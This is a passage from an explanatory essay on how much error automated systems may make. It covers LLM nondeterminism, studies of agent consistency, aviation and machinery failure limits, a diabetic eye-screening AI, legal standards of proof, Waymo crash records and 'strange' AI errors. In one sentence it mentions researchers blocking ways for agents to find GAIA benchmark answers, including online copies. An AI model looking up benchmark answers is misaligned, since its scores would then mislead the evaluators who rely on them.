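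Rounding would cause no variation if the additions always took place in the same order. The order can change because the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the most efficient way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. A request sent at a busy hour can therefore get slightly different arithmetic from the same request sent at a quiet one. Engineers often assume that the order changes because thousands of processor cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines found that a server running a language model does exactly the same arithmetic when given exactly the same set of requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the arithmetic can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

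To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds with the standard software. The company attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code.

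Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces were correct. If the most probable continuation had been a false birthplace, the fix would have produced it 1,000 times.

Removing variation also makes errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 passengers send the refund agent identical, valid requests, and it approves each with a probability of 60%. It will wrongly refuse about 400 of them. If engineers instead run the agent once and give everyone that answer, it will wrongly refuse either all 1,000 or none. Using the agent's most frequent answer would help these passengers because that answer is right, but it would cause more errors on requests the agent usually gets wrong.

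### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents vary by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The researchers excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Their protocol called for five runs of each task at temperature zero. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have no temperature setting that users can change, so they ran on their providers' defaults. Ordinary sampling may therefore account for some of their variation.

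The measure that bears most directly on randomness is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)^2,

and the researchers average the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes in five runs score 0.36. The refund agent's three in five would score 0.04.

The team's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87 across the two sets of tasks combined. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.8% of attempts, according to Princeton's *Agent*, and the matching entry in Princeton's *Benchmark* lists its outcome consistency as 0.60. With five runs per task, an average of 0.60 means that on between 42% and 63% of the tasks the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so one run of those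 tasks would have been a poor guide to the next.

High consistency does not show that a model is accurate. The least accurate of the 15 models on GAIA got only 12.9% of answers right, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest in the table. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that an older Anthropic model succeeded in only 20.5% of attempts but had a consistency of 0.761, mostly failing the same tasks every time.

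Newer models improved much more in accuracy than in consistency. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 60.3% for GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose from 0.795 to 0.829 (Princeton, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). With only 26 tasks, a single task going from mixed to unanimous results would raise consistency by about that much. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem.

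Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought only small improvements in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Error rates could still have fallen in that time, because their reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy. It averages three qualities: how consistent an agent is, how well its stated confidence predicts its success, and how well its accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability of working correctly over a stated period under stated conditions, and by that definition GPT-5.5 is clearly more reliable than GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that the engineering definition does not yet fit agents with open-ended tasks, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure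 or which conditions to include. It might be a better fit for a system that handles one kind of benefit claim.

The researchers have also corrected the scores over time. An earlier version of the outcome consistency formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, which made agents look more erratic than they were. The researchers also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including through copies posted online. Neither set of tasks involves medical or legal decisions, and the team used only one software setup for each. It had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and its list does not include Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

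METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, in a different way. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

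The gap between the two horizons suggests that the model's failures are not only random slips. If the model slipped at random at a constant rate per hour of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours. The estimate is 3 hours, which suggests that some fairly short tasks are especially hard for the model. This evidence is indirect, since both horizons come from a curve fitted across many tasks. Even at the 80% horizon, the model would still fail one task in five.

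### What inconsistency does to the people affected

Inconsistency does harm even when it does not increase the number of errors. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline risks its reputation and possibly legal liability if it refuses one passenger a refund and pays another in the same position. A lottery can be fair when a school has too few places for children with equal claims, and parents may accept the result if the school announces the method in advance. But a passenger who meets the conditions for a refund is entitled to it, and a random refusal denies the passenger something the airline owes.

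Randomness also benefits people who keep trying. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an invalid claim each time it is submitted, and claimants can resubmit as often as they like. Someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one approval. An honest claimant who accepts the first refusal, perhaps because she finds the form difficult, doesn't get this benefit.

Making the system deterministic would guarantee the same answer only to people who send exactly the same input, and two claimants in the same position rarely describe it in the same words. Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of rewording tasks without changing their meaning. They divided each agent's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the originals, and on the GAIA benchmark the ratios ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. A deterministic system with a low ratio would give a claimant the same answer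 each time she sent the same request, but that answer could depend on whether she wrote "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

Variation also makes appeals harder. If a reviewer reruns a refused claim and the system approves it, she cannot tell whether the refusal was a fluke or the software has changed since. Agents that act in several steps are even harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, so a second run may not repeat the steps that led to the first decision.

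An agency can reduce this problem without giving up randomness. Software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the agency records the seed, the exact input and the version of the model, and fixes the order of the arithmetic, a later run should produce the same output. An agency that rents a model over the internet may control only the input. In that case, it can keep the original output and the record of each step but cannot promise to reproduce them.

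Reproducing a decision does not show that it was correct, either. An appeals officer who reran the Robodebt calculation would have got the same debt and could have found the mistake only by comparing the averaged income with the person's payslips.

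## How much error safety standards, medicine and law accept

Regulators of aircraft, industrial machinery and medical tests accept some failures and errors but limit how often they may happen. Courts do something similar when they decide how much proof is enough. This supports the weaker reading of premise 3, that errors become unacceptable above some rate. It gives little support to the stronger reading, that no rate is low enough, although aviation and law both have some rules that a low error rate cannot satisfy.

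### Safety levels for machinery

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* distinguishes two measures of failure, and the standard uses both. One is the probability that equipment fails when it is needed, which suits a valve that is idle nearly all the time and shuts when the pressure in a chemical plant's tank gets too high. The other is how often equipment fails per hour, which suits a controller that works continuously to keep a machine below a certain speed.

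| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

According to the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the first column covers only functions that are needed at most once a year, so it doesn't permit a system that is used more often to be wrong nearly 10% of the time. A function that is needed once a year and fails one time in ten fails about once every ten years, or 88,000 hours, which is close to the hourly limit for the same level. The other rows match in the same way. The SIL 2 limit of 1 in 100 demands means one failure a century for a valve that the plant needs once a year, but if a benefits agency borrowed that limit for a system that decides a million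 claims a year, it would be accepting up to 10,000 dangerous failures a year.

Carmakers have their own safety levels, from A to D (Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*). Engineers rate each malfunction by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could keep control. Only the worst combination gets level D, which corresponds to roughly one failure in 100 million hours. An airbag that inflates without a crash is a level D malfunction, while the loss of both rear lights is level A. Lohn expects some functions to move to stricter levels as cars become more automated, because drivers will be less able to step in.

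### Failures per decision and failures per hour

Nobody can compare a rate per decision with a rate per hour without knowing how many decisions the system makes in an hour. The conversion is

failures per hour = decisions per hour × probability of failure per decision.

A system that fails once in a million decisions and makes one decision an hour will fail about once in 114 years. If it makes ten decisions a second, it will fail about every 28 hours.

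Lohn also starts from a failure limit and calculates how accurate software that classifies ten images a second would have to be. To stay within one failure per 1,000 hours, the loosest hourly limit he lists for aviation, the software could misclassify only one image in 36 million, an accuracy of about 99.999997%. When he wrote in 2020, the best image classifiers were wrong more than once in 100 images on a standard test. His accuracy figures are now old, but that error rate was at least 360,000 times the limit.

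This calculation counts every error on a single image as a dangerous failure, which is too strict for many uses. A car's camera records the same pedestrian many times, and missing her in one image may not matter if the software recognises her in the next. Missing her in all of them could kill her, and the software tends to repeat a miss because successive images are nearly identical. Engineers therefore have to work out how often errors on single images make the whole braking function fail, which they cannot do from the accuracy figure alone.

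### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large passenger aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), bases the permitted probability of a failure on the harm it would do.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience to passengers | no limit |
| Minor | some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
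| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them. This limited each failure to at most once in a billion hours.

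Even this limit leaves some risk. If a fleet flies 10 million hours over its lifetime, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has a 1% chance of happening in that time. If the aircraft has 100 such possible failures, all exactly at the limit and independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. The FAA does not treat the limits as accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft designed under them and its other rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

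One of those other rules is close to the strict reading of premise 3. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer cannot avoid this rule by calculating that a part would fail only once in a billion hours. But the rule forbids designs in which safety depends on one part, and the same part may be acceptable in an aircraft that can land safely without it.

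### Why software has no permitted failure rate

The industry standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets no maximum failure rate. It states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures" (quoted in Lohn). Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails by running 1,000 identical relays and counting the failures. But they learn no more from running 1,000 copies of a program on the same inputs than from running one, because every copy has the same mistakes.

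In aviation, the severity of a possible failure determines how carefully engineers must develop the software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, describes the procedure. Engineers work out what would happen if the aircraft lost a function, then assign that function a development assurance level from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophe). A stricter level requires more rigorous work to show that the requirements are complete and correct and that the software meets them, but nobody has to state the probability that a mistake remains.

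Aviation treats pilots in a similar way. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. The safety analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and respond without an excessive workload. Regulators have set no permitted error rate for the software and people that passengers already depend on.

This procedure is harder to apply to learned systems, because much of their behaviour has no written requirement to check it against. Delseny and colleagues found that the existing standards did not cover activities such as collecting data and training a model. They also report that EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, did not recommend AI for anything above level 0, which is below the lowest level in the machinery table. This restricts learned systems in a high-stakes domain, but the difficulties they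 describe are in showing that a system is safe, and they do not claim that every possible error is intolerable.

A learned system can also cause an accident when nothing has broken. For example, a car's camera and software can work as designed, and the car can still fail to recognise a pedestrian. Carmakers developed a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such cases. In one of its examples, automatic emergency braking, engineers use traffic data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, then require dangerous events with it to be rarer than that. French railways similarly require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Both rules set the limit by comparison with current risk, and neither requires zero risk.

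### An eye test that misses one case in eight

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The program IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina taken in a general practice and decides, without a specialist, whether the patient has more than mild retinal disease. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

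Before the main trial, the researchers discussed its accuracy targets with the FDA. The program was to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of patients without it (its specificity). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 819 of the 900 people who enrolled at ten clinics. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the program. Expert photographers took more detailed images for a specialist reading centre, whose verdict counted as correct.

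| | Program detected disease | Program cleared patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No or mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, so the program met both targets. But the trial's formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which were lower than the targets. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the 85% target. The program's maker, IDx, funded the trial, but a contractor kept the software locked so that the company couldn't access it during the trial.

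The program missed about one diseased patient in eight, though it detected all 16 with the most advanced form. About one in 23 of the people it cleared had the disease. The consequences of its errors help explain why the FDA could accept them. Patients who are wrongly referred see an eye specialist before any treatment begins. Those who are wrongly cleared may start treatment late, but guidelines recommend another examination within a year. The FDA still listed unnecessary procedures after false positives as a risk to health, and authorised the program subject to special controls such as clinical performance testing.

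The program missed disease in 25 of 819 tests, or about 3%. Aviation's limit for any one catastrophic failure is two in a billion on a two-hour flight. Regulators accepted both rates, though the first is about 15 million times the second. Unlike a crash, a missed case can still be caught at the next year's test.

More recent approvals vary in how much they let software decide alone. In April 2026 TytoCare (2026) announced that the FDA had created a new device category for its software, which detects bulging of the eardrum in videos. The software informs patients but gives clinicians its results as decision support, so it has a more advisory role than IDx-DR. In Europe, regulatory certification in September 2026 reportedly allowed the company Vara's software to issue reports on normal breast screens with no radiologist reviewing them (Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions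 and File Reports*). If the software acts alone only when it finds nothing wrong, the main concern is a missed cancer, which high specificity does not prevent.

Meeting an accuracy target does not show that patients end up healthier. The IDx-DR trial compared the program's results with a reading centre's and did not follow patients to see who kept their sight. Few devices have even this much evidence. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then observe what happens. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

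### The risk of wrongly taking away a benefit

In 1972 US officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and a questionnaire he had completed. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and American courts still use the test from that case. They weigh what further safeguards would cost the government against how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to take it away wrongly, and how much the safeguards would reduce that risk. Roughly, the law requires a safeguard when the wrongful losses it would prevent matter more than its cost.

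The Court knew that some people would wrongly lose their benefits. It accepted that risk partly because they could have a hearing later and recover the missing payments, and because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on being poor. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited. Both cases involved the same kind of mistake, but the Court allowed less risk of it in *Goldberg*, where people could suffer more harm before it was corrected.

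The balancing test would probably favour human review in the hypothetical benefits agency. Checking all its flags would take 14,650 hours. If the caseworkers caught all 19,800 wrong ones, the work would come to about 45 minutes for each honest claimant spared from losing her income. It would be hard to argue that this is too much work, though real caseworkers would miss some of the wrong flags.

The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about the error rate. The share of decisions that officials later reversed ranged from 3.3% of the total to 58.6% of certain appealed cases, depending on which decisions the parties counted. The Court replied that such statistics alone are rarely enough to judge whether a procedure is fair. An agency that automates decisions will face the same dispute, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those it has refused.

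Standards of proof also balance two kinds of error. In most civil cases, a claimant wins if her account is more likely true than not. A criminal court must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict, which reduces wrongful convictions but means that more guilty people are acquitted. A court could guarantee that it never convicts an innocent person only by acquitting everyone.

### A threshold from the cost of each error

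The choice between two kinds of error has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of stopping an honest claim, and C_FN the cost of paying a fraudulent one. If the agency stops the claim, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it pays, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Stopping is better when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

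If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, like the civil standard of proof. If a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, so an agency that stops payment on every claim it flags should flag only those with a probability of fraud above 0.9. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 0.91, though courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt.

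Only 32% of the agency's flags are correct, well below the 90% threshold. If the agency stopped every flagged claim, it would wrongly stop 19,800 claims and miss 500 frauds. Counting each wrongful stop as nine missed frauds, those errors would be as bad as 178,700 missed frauds. If the agency switched the system off and paid every claim, it would miss 10,000 frauds. By this weighting, automatic stopping is almost 18 times worse than having no fraud detection.

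The same flag may still justify an action that does less harm when the flag is wrong. Suppose an unnecessary review does one-twentieth as much harm as a missed fraud, and a review always finds the fraud. The threshold for sending a claim to a caseworker is then 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%, and a flag that is right 32% of the time is well above it. The clinic made a similar choice when it lowered its cut-off for illness B from 1 to 0.5. At a reading of 0.5 the probability of B is 27%, so that cut-off makes sense if missing B is about 2.7 times as bad as wrongly diagnosing it.

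The rule works only if the system's probabilities are right. Suppose the system gives 100 claims a 95% probability of fraud, but only 70 are fraudulent. The agency will stop them all, and the 30 wrongful stops will do as much harm as 270 missed frauds. Paying all 100 would have missed only 70 frauds. An agency that uses the rule therefore needs a system that is well calibrated as well as accurate.

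### Who sets the costs

Somebody has to decide that wrongly stopping a benefit is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, and that number can't be calculated from data about past claims. A developer who maximises accuracy is also deciding how to weigh the two errors, because accuracy counts them equally. The aviation regulator publishes its severity classes and limits, so airlines, passengers and critics can dispute them, whereas a benefits agency can hide the same kind of judgement in a software setting that claimants never see.

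The agency also has a reason to choose badly, because it saves money when it stops a claim, while most of the harm from a mistake falls on the honest claimant. Under Robodebt, for example, the government stood to collect the debts and left people to disprove them. A body that answers to both claimants and taxpayers, such as a legislature or an independent regulator, should set the cost figures, and they should be public.

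Even a fair average of the harm from losing a payment will be wrong for many people. If a claimant has savings, losing a month's payment might be only twice as bad as a missed fraud, which gives a threshold of 67%. If she would lose her home, it might be 50 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 98%. An agency could set separate thresholds, but it would then have to ask claimants about their savings and treat equally strong evidence differently. It would be simpler to set a single threshold high enough to protect the claimants with the most to lose, though the agency would then miss more fraud.

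### Wrongs that should not have a price

Some people will object that a wrongful conviction or an unjustified loss of benefits should not be traded against savings elsewhere. A claimant who meets the conditions has a right to her money, even if the agency's errors are worth it on average. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the *Mathews* test in 1976 for valuing procedures only for the accuracy they add. People may also want a hearing because it is degrading to have officials decide their case without listening to them.

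The objection is right about known errors, because the cost rule applies only to decisions under uncertainty. A court may accept a standard of proof under which it will convict some innocent people, but it may not convict a man it knows to be innocent in order to deter crime. Similarly, once the agency learns that it has wrongly stopped a claim, it must restore the payments even if correcting the mistake costs more than the claim is worth.

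The objection fails if it demands zero risk. If a wrongful stop is treated as infinitely bad, the threshold rises to 1, and the agency may stop a claim only when it is certain of fraud. Human caseworkers are never certain either, so the agency could not stop any claims. By the same reasoning, a criminal court could not convict anyone.

Some absolute limits do not depend on error rates, so this reply does not count against them. The Dutch childcare system treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud, and a legislature may forbid an agency to do this even if it would catch more fraud. Someone may also hold that no machine should ever choose whom to kill. That position would rule out even a weapon that never made a mistake, so it does not depend on premise 1 or premise 2.

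## Whether making fewer errors than people is enough

People make errors too, and if a system is excluded, somebody still has to drive the passenger home or assess the claim. If the system would make fewer errors than that person, excluding it leads to more errors. The most common reply to the argument from guaranteed error is therefore that whichever of the two makes fewer errors should make the decision.

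If people err with probability p_H on each case and a system errs with probability p_M, switching to the system prevents n × (p_H − p_M) errors on average over n cases. An agency whose caseworkers misjudge 3% of 1,000,000 claims would avoid 10,000 errors by switching to a system that misjudges 2%. The system would still make 20,000 errors. Premises 1 and 2 imply that it would make some, but they give the agency no reason to prefer its caseworkers.

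This calculation assumes that people and the system face the same cases, that their errors do equal harm on average, and that somebody can count the errors of both. Driving comes closer to meeting these assumptions than most high-stakes uses of AI.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, compares the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with those of human drivers. Waymo's crashes came from the reports that federal rules require, and human drivers' crashes came from state police records. The human data covered only the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places.

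The study compared crashes per mile for three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo's rate was lower for all three, and chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo, although the study could have missed a modest increase in a rare type.

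Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It gives the percentage reduction for each outcome and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these approximate totals:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

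The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes. With a count that small, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in many of these another driver probably ran into the Waymo. A Waymo may sometimes contribute by stopping unexpectedly. After a collision in Denver in August 2026, two drivers complained that a Waymo had stopped for no reason, while the company said the car was yielding to a pedestrian. Police blamed one of the drivers for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

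More driving still brings more crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, even though its crash rate per million miles is falling. We would expect the count to rise under Premise 2, but a city cannot tell from the count alone whether its streets have become more dangerous.

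### How fair the human benchmark is

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The company defends this because it wants to know what happens when its cars replace existing traffic, which a city deciding whether to admit them also needs to know. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive herself needs a comparison with similar drivers, but their crash rate is hard to calculate because nobody has a good count of the miles they drive. Insurance data help show whether Waymo's advantage comes simply from having newer cars. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

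Waymo's measured advantage also depends on how it adjusts the human benchmark. It assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers. It also gives more weight to crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day.

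*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the companies' accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% below theirs, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

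IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS also used human crash rates for whole urban areas, while Waymo weighted the human rates towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive. This difference may explain some of the gap, since denser neighbourhoods tend to have more crashes.

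IIHS provides an independent check on the crash counts, but it had to take the mileage from Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types. The evidence therefore supports a claim about Waymo's cars but gives little support for one about driverless cars in general.

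### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars by late August 2026 and reported that the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw him against an empty Waymo.

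The published rates also cover only surface streets. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars there an "imminent hazard". Three of them had driven into the same closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar failures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

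Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not have raised its injury rate even if the comparison had covered freeways. Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not raise the injury rate either. The school district in Austin documented 19 such violations, and in one a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

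Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars over this fault in December 2025. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the work was complete (Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January, causing injuries that Teoh and colleagues describe as minor.

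Waymo's totals exclude crashes that one of its cars may have helped to cause without being hit, because police records also leave out vehicles that were not hit. The totals do include injury crashes in which a Waymo car's odd behaviour led to contact with it, so these failures do not overturn the result for surface streets. But a good average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how safely the cars drive in freeway construction zones. California restricted Waymo only where the problem arose and let it keep operating on other streets.

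### When one of the outcomes stays hidden

People can usually see a crash, whether a person or an AI system was driving. In some other fields, the decision can prevent anyone from checking whether it was correct. When an American judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether the police arrested him again. If she jails him, nobody learns what he would have done.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police later rearrest 105 of those released. An algorithm would also release 700, but it would jail 200 people whom the judges released and free 200 whom they jailed. Court records show that 70 of the people it would jail were rearrested, so jailing them would have prevented those arrests. There are no such records for the 200 it would free, because they were in jail. The total would fall from 105 to 55 if 20 of them were arrested after release, but rise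 to 135 if 100 were. An analyst could estimate the number from released defendants with similar files, but a judge may have jailed someone for a reason missing from the file, such as a threat the defendant made in court.

Randomly assigning cases to judges would help, because strict and lenient judges would then see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 150 are arrested again, while a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 and 105 are arrested again. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 900 and have the algorithm choose the 200 it rates as most dangerous to jail. If 80 of those 200 were arrested again, then so were 70 of the other 700, a third fewer than under the strict judge. Every outcome in this comparison is on record because it uses only defendants who were released. However, it tests only the algorithm's choice of the additional 200 people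 to jail, because the lenient judge had already chosen the first 100.

Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of error. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that many crimes never lead to an arrest and that police may be selective about whom they arrest. An algorithm that learns from arrests could therefore predict arrests better than judges do without predicting crime any better. Similarly, if a benefits agency wrongly refuses a claimant and she gives up, its records may never show the mistake.

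### Errors that no person would make

A system that makes fewer errors than people may not do less harm. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the AI's better record does not automatically make its answer more justified, because it also matters how far wrong each of them can be.

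They call an error strange if it meets two conditions. The first is that people would not notice the feature of the input that triggers it, or would think that feature irrelevant. The second is that people would find the output radically wrong if they knew the truth. In a well-known example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Unaltered photographs can produce such errors too. In medicine, an obscure pattern in a scan might lead a system to diagnose meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour.

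An error's strangeness matters if it makes the error more harmful or harder to catch. The oncologist makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases and the AI makes 10, so the AI does more harm in total only if its average error is more than five times as harmful. That could happen, because hospitals have built their checks around the mistakes people usually make, and someone who doesn't already know about the tumour wouldn't find a diagnosis of meningitis absurd.

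Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a rule that would admit only models whose answers never differ from the truth by more than an agreed limit. They object that testing cannot prove a model will stay within the limit on every input, and that the rule could exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones with more familiar errors. In the oncology example, choosing the familiar errors would mean 40 more errors per 1,000 cases. They conclude that people will have to accept strange errors until there is a theory that predicts them.

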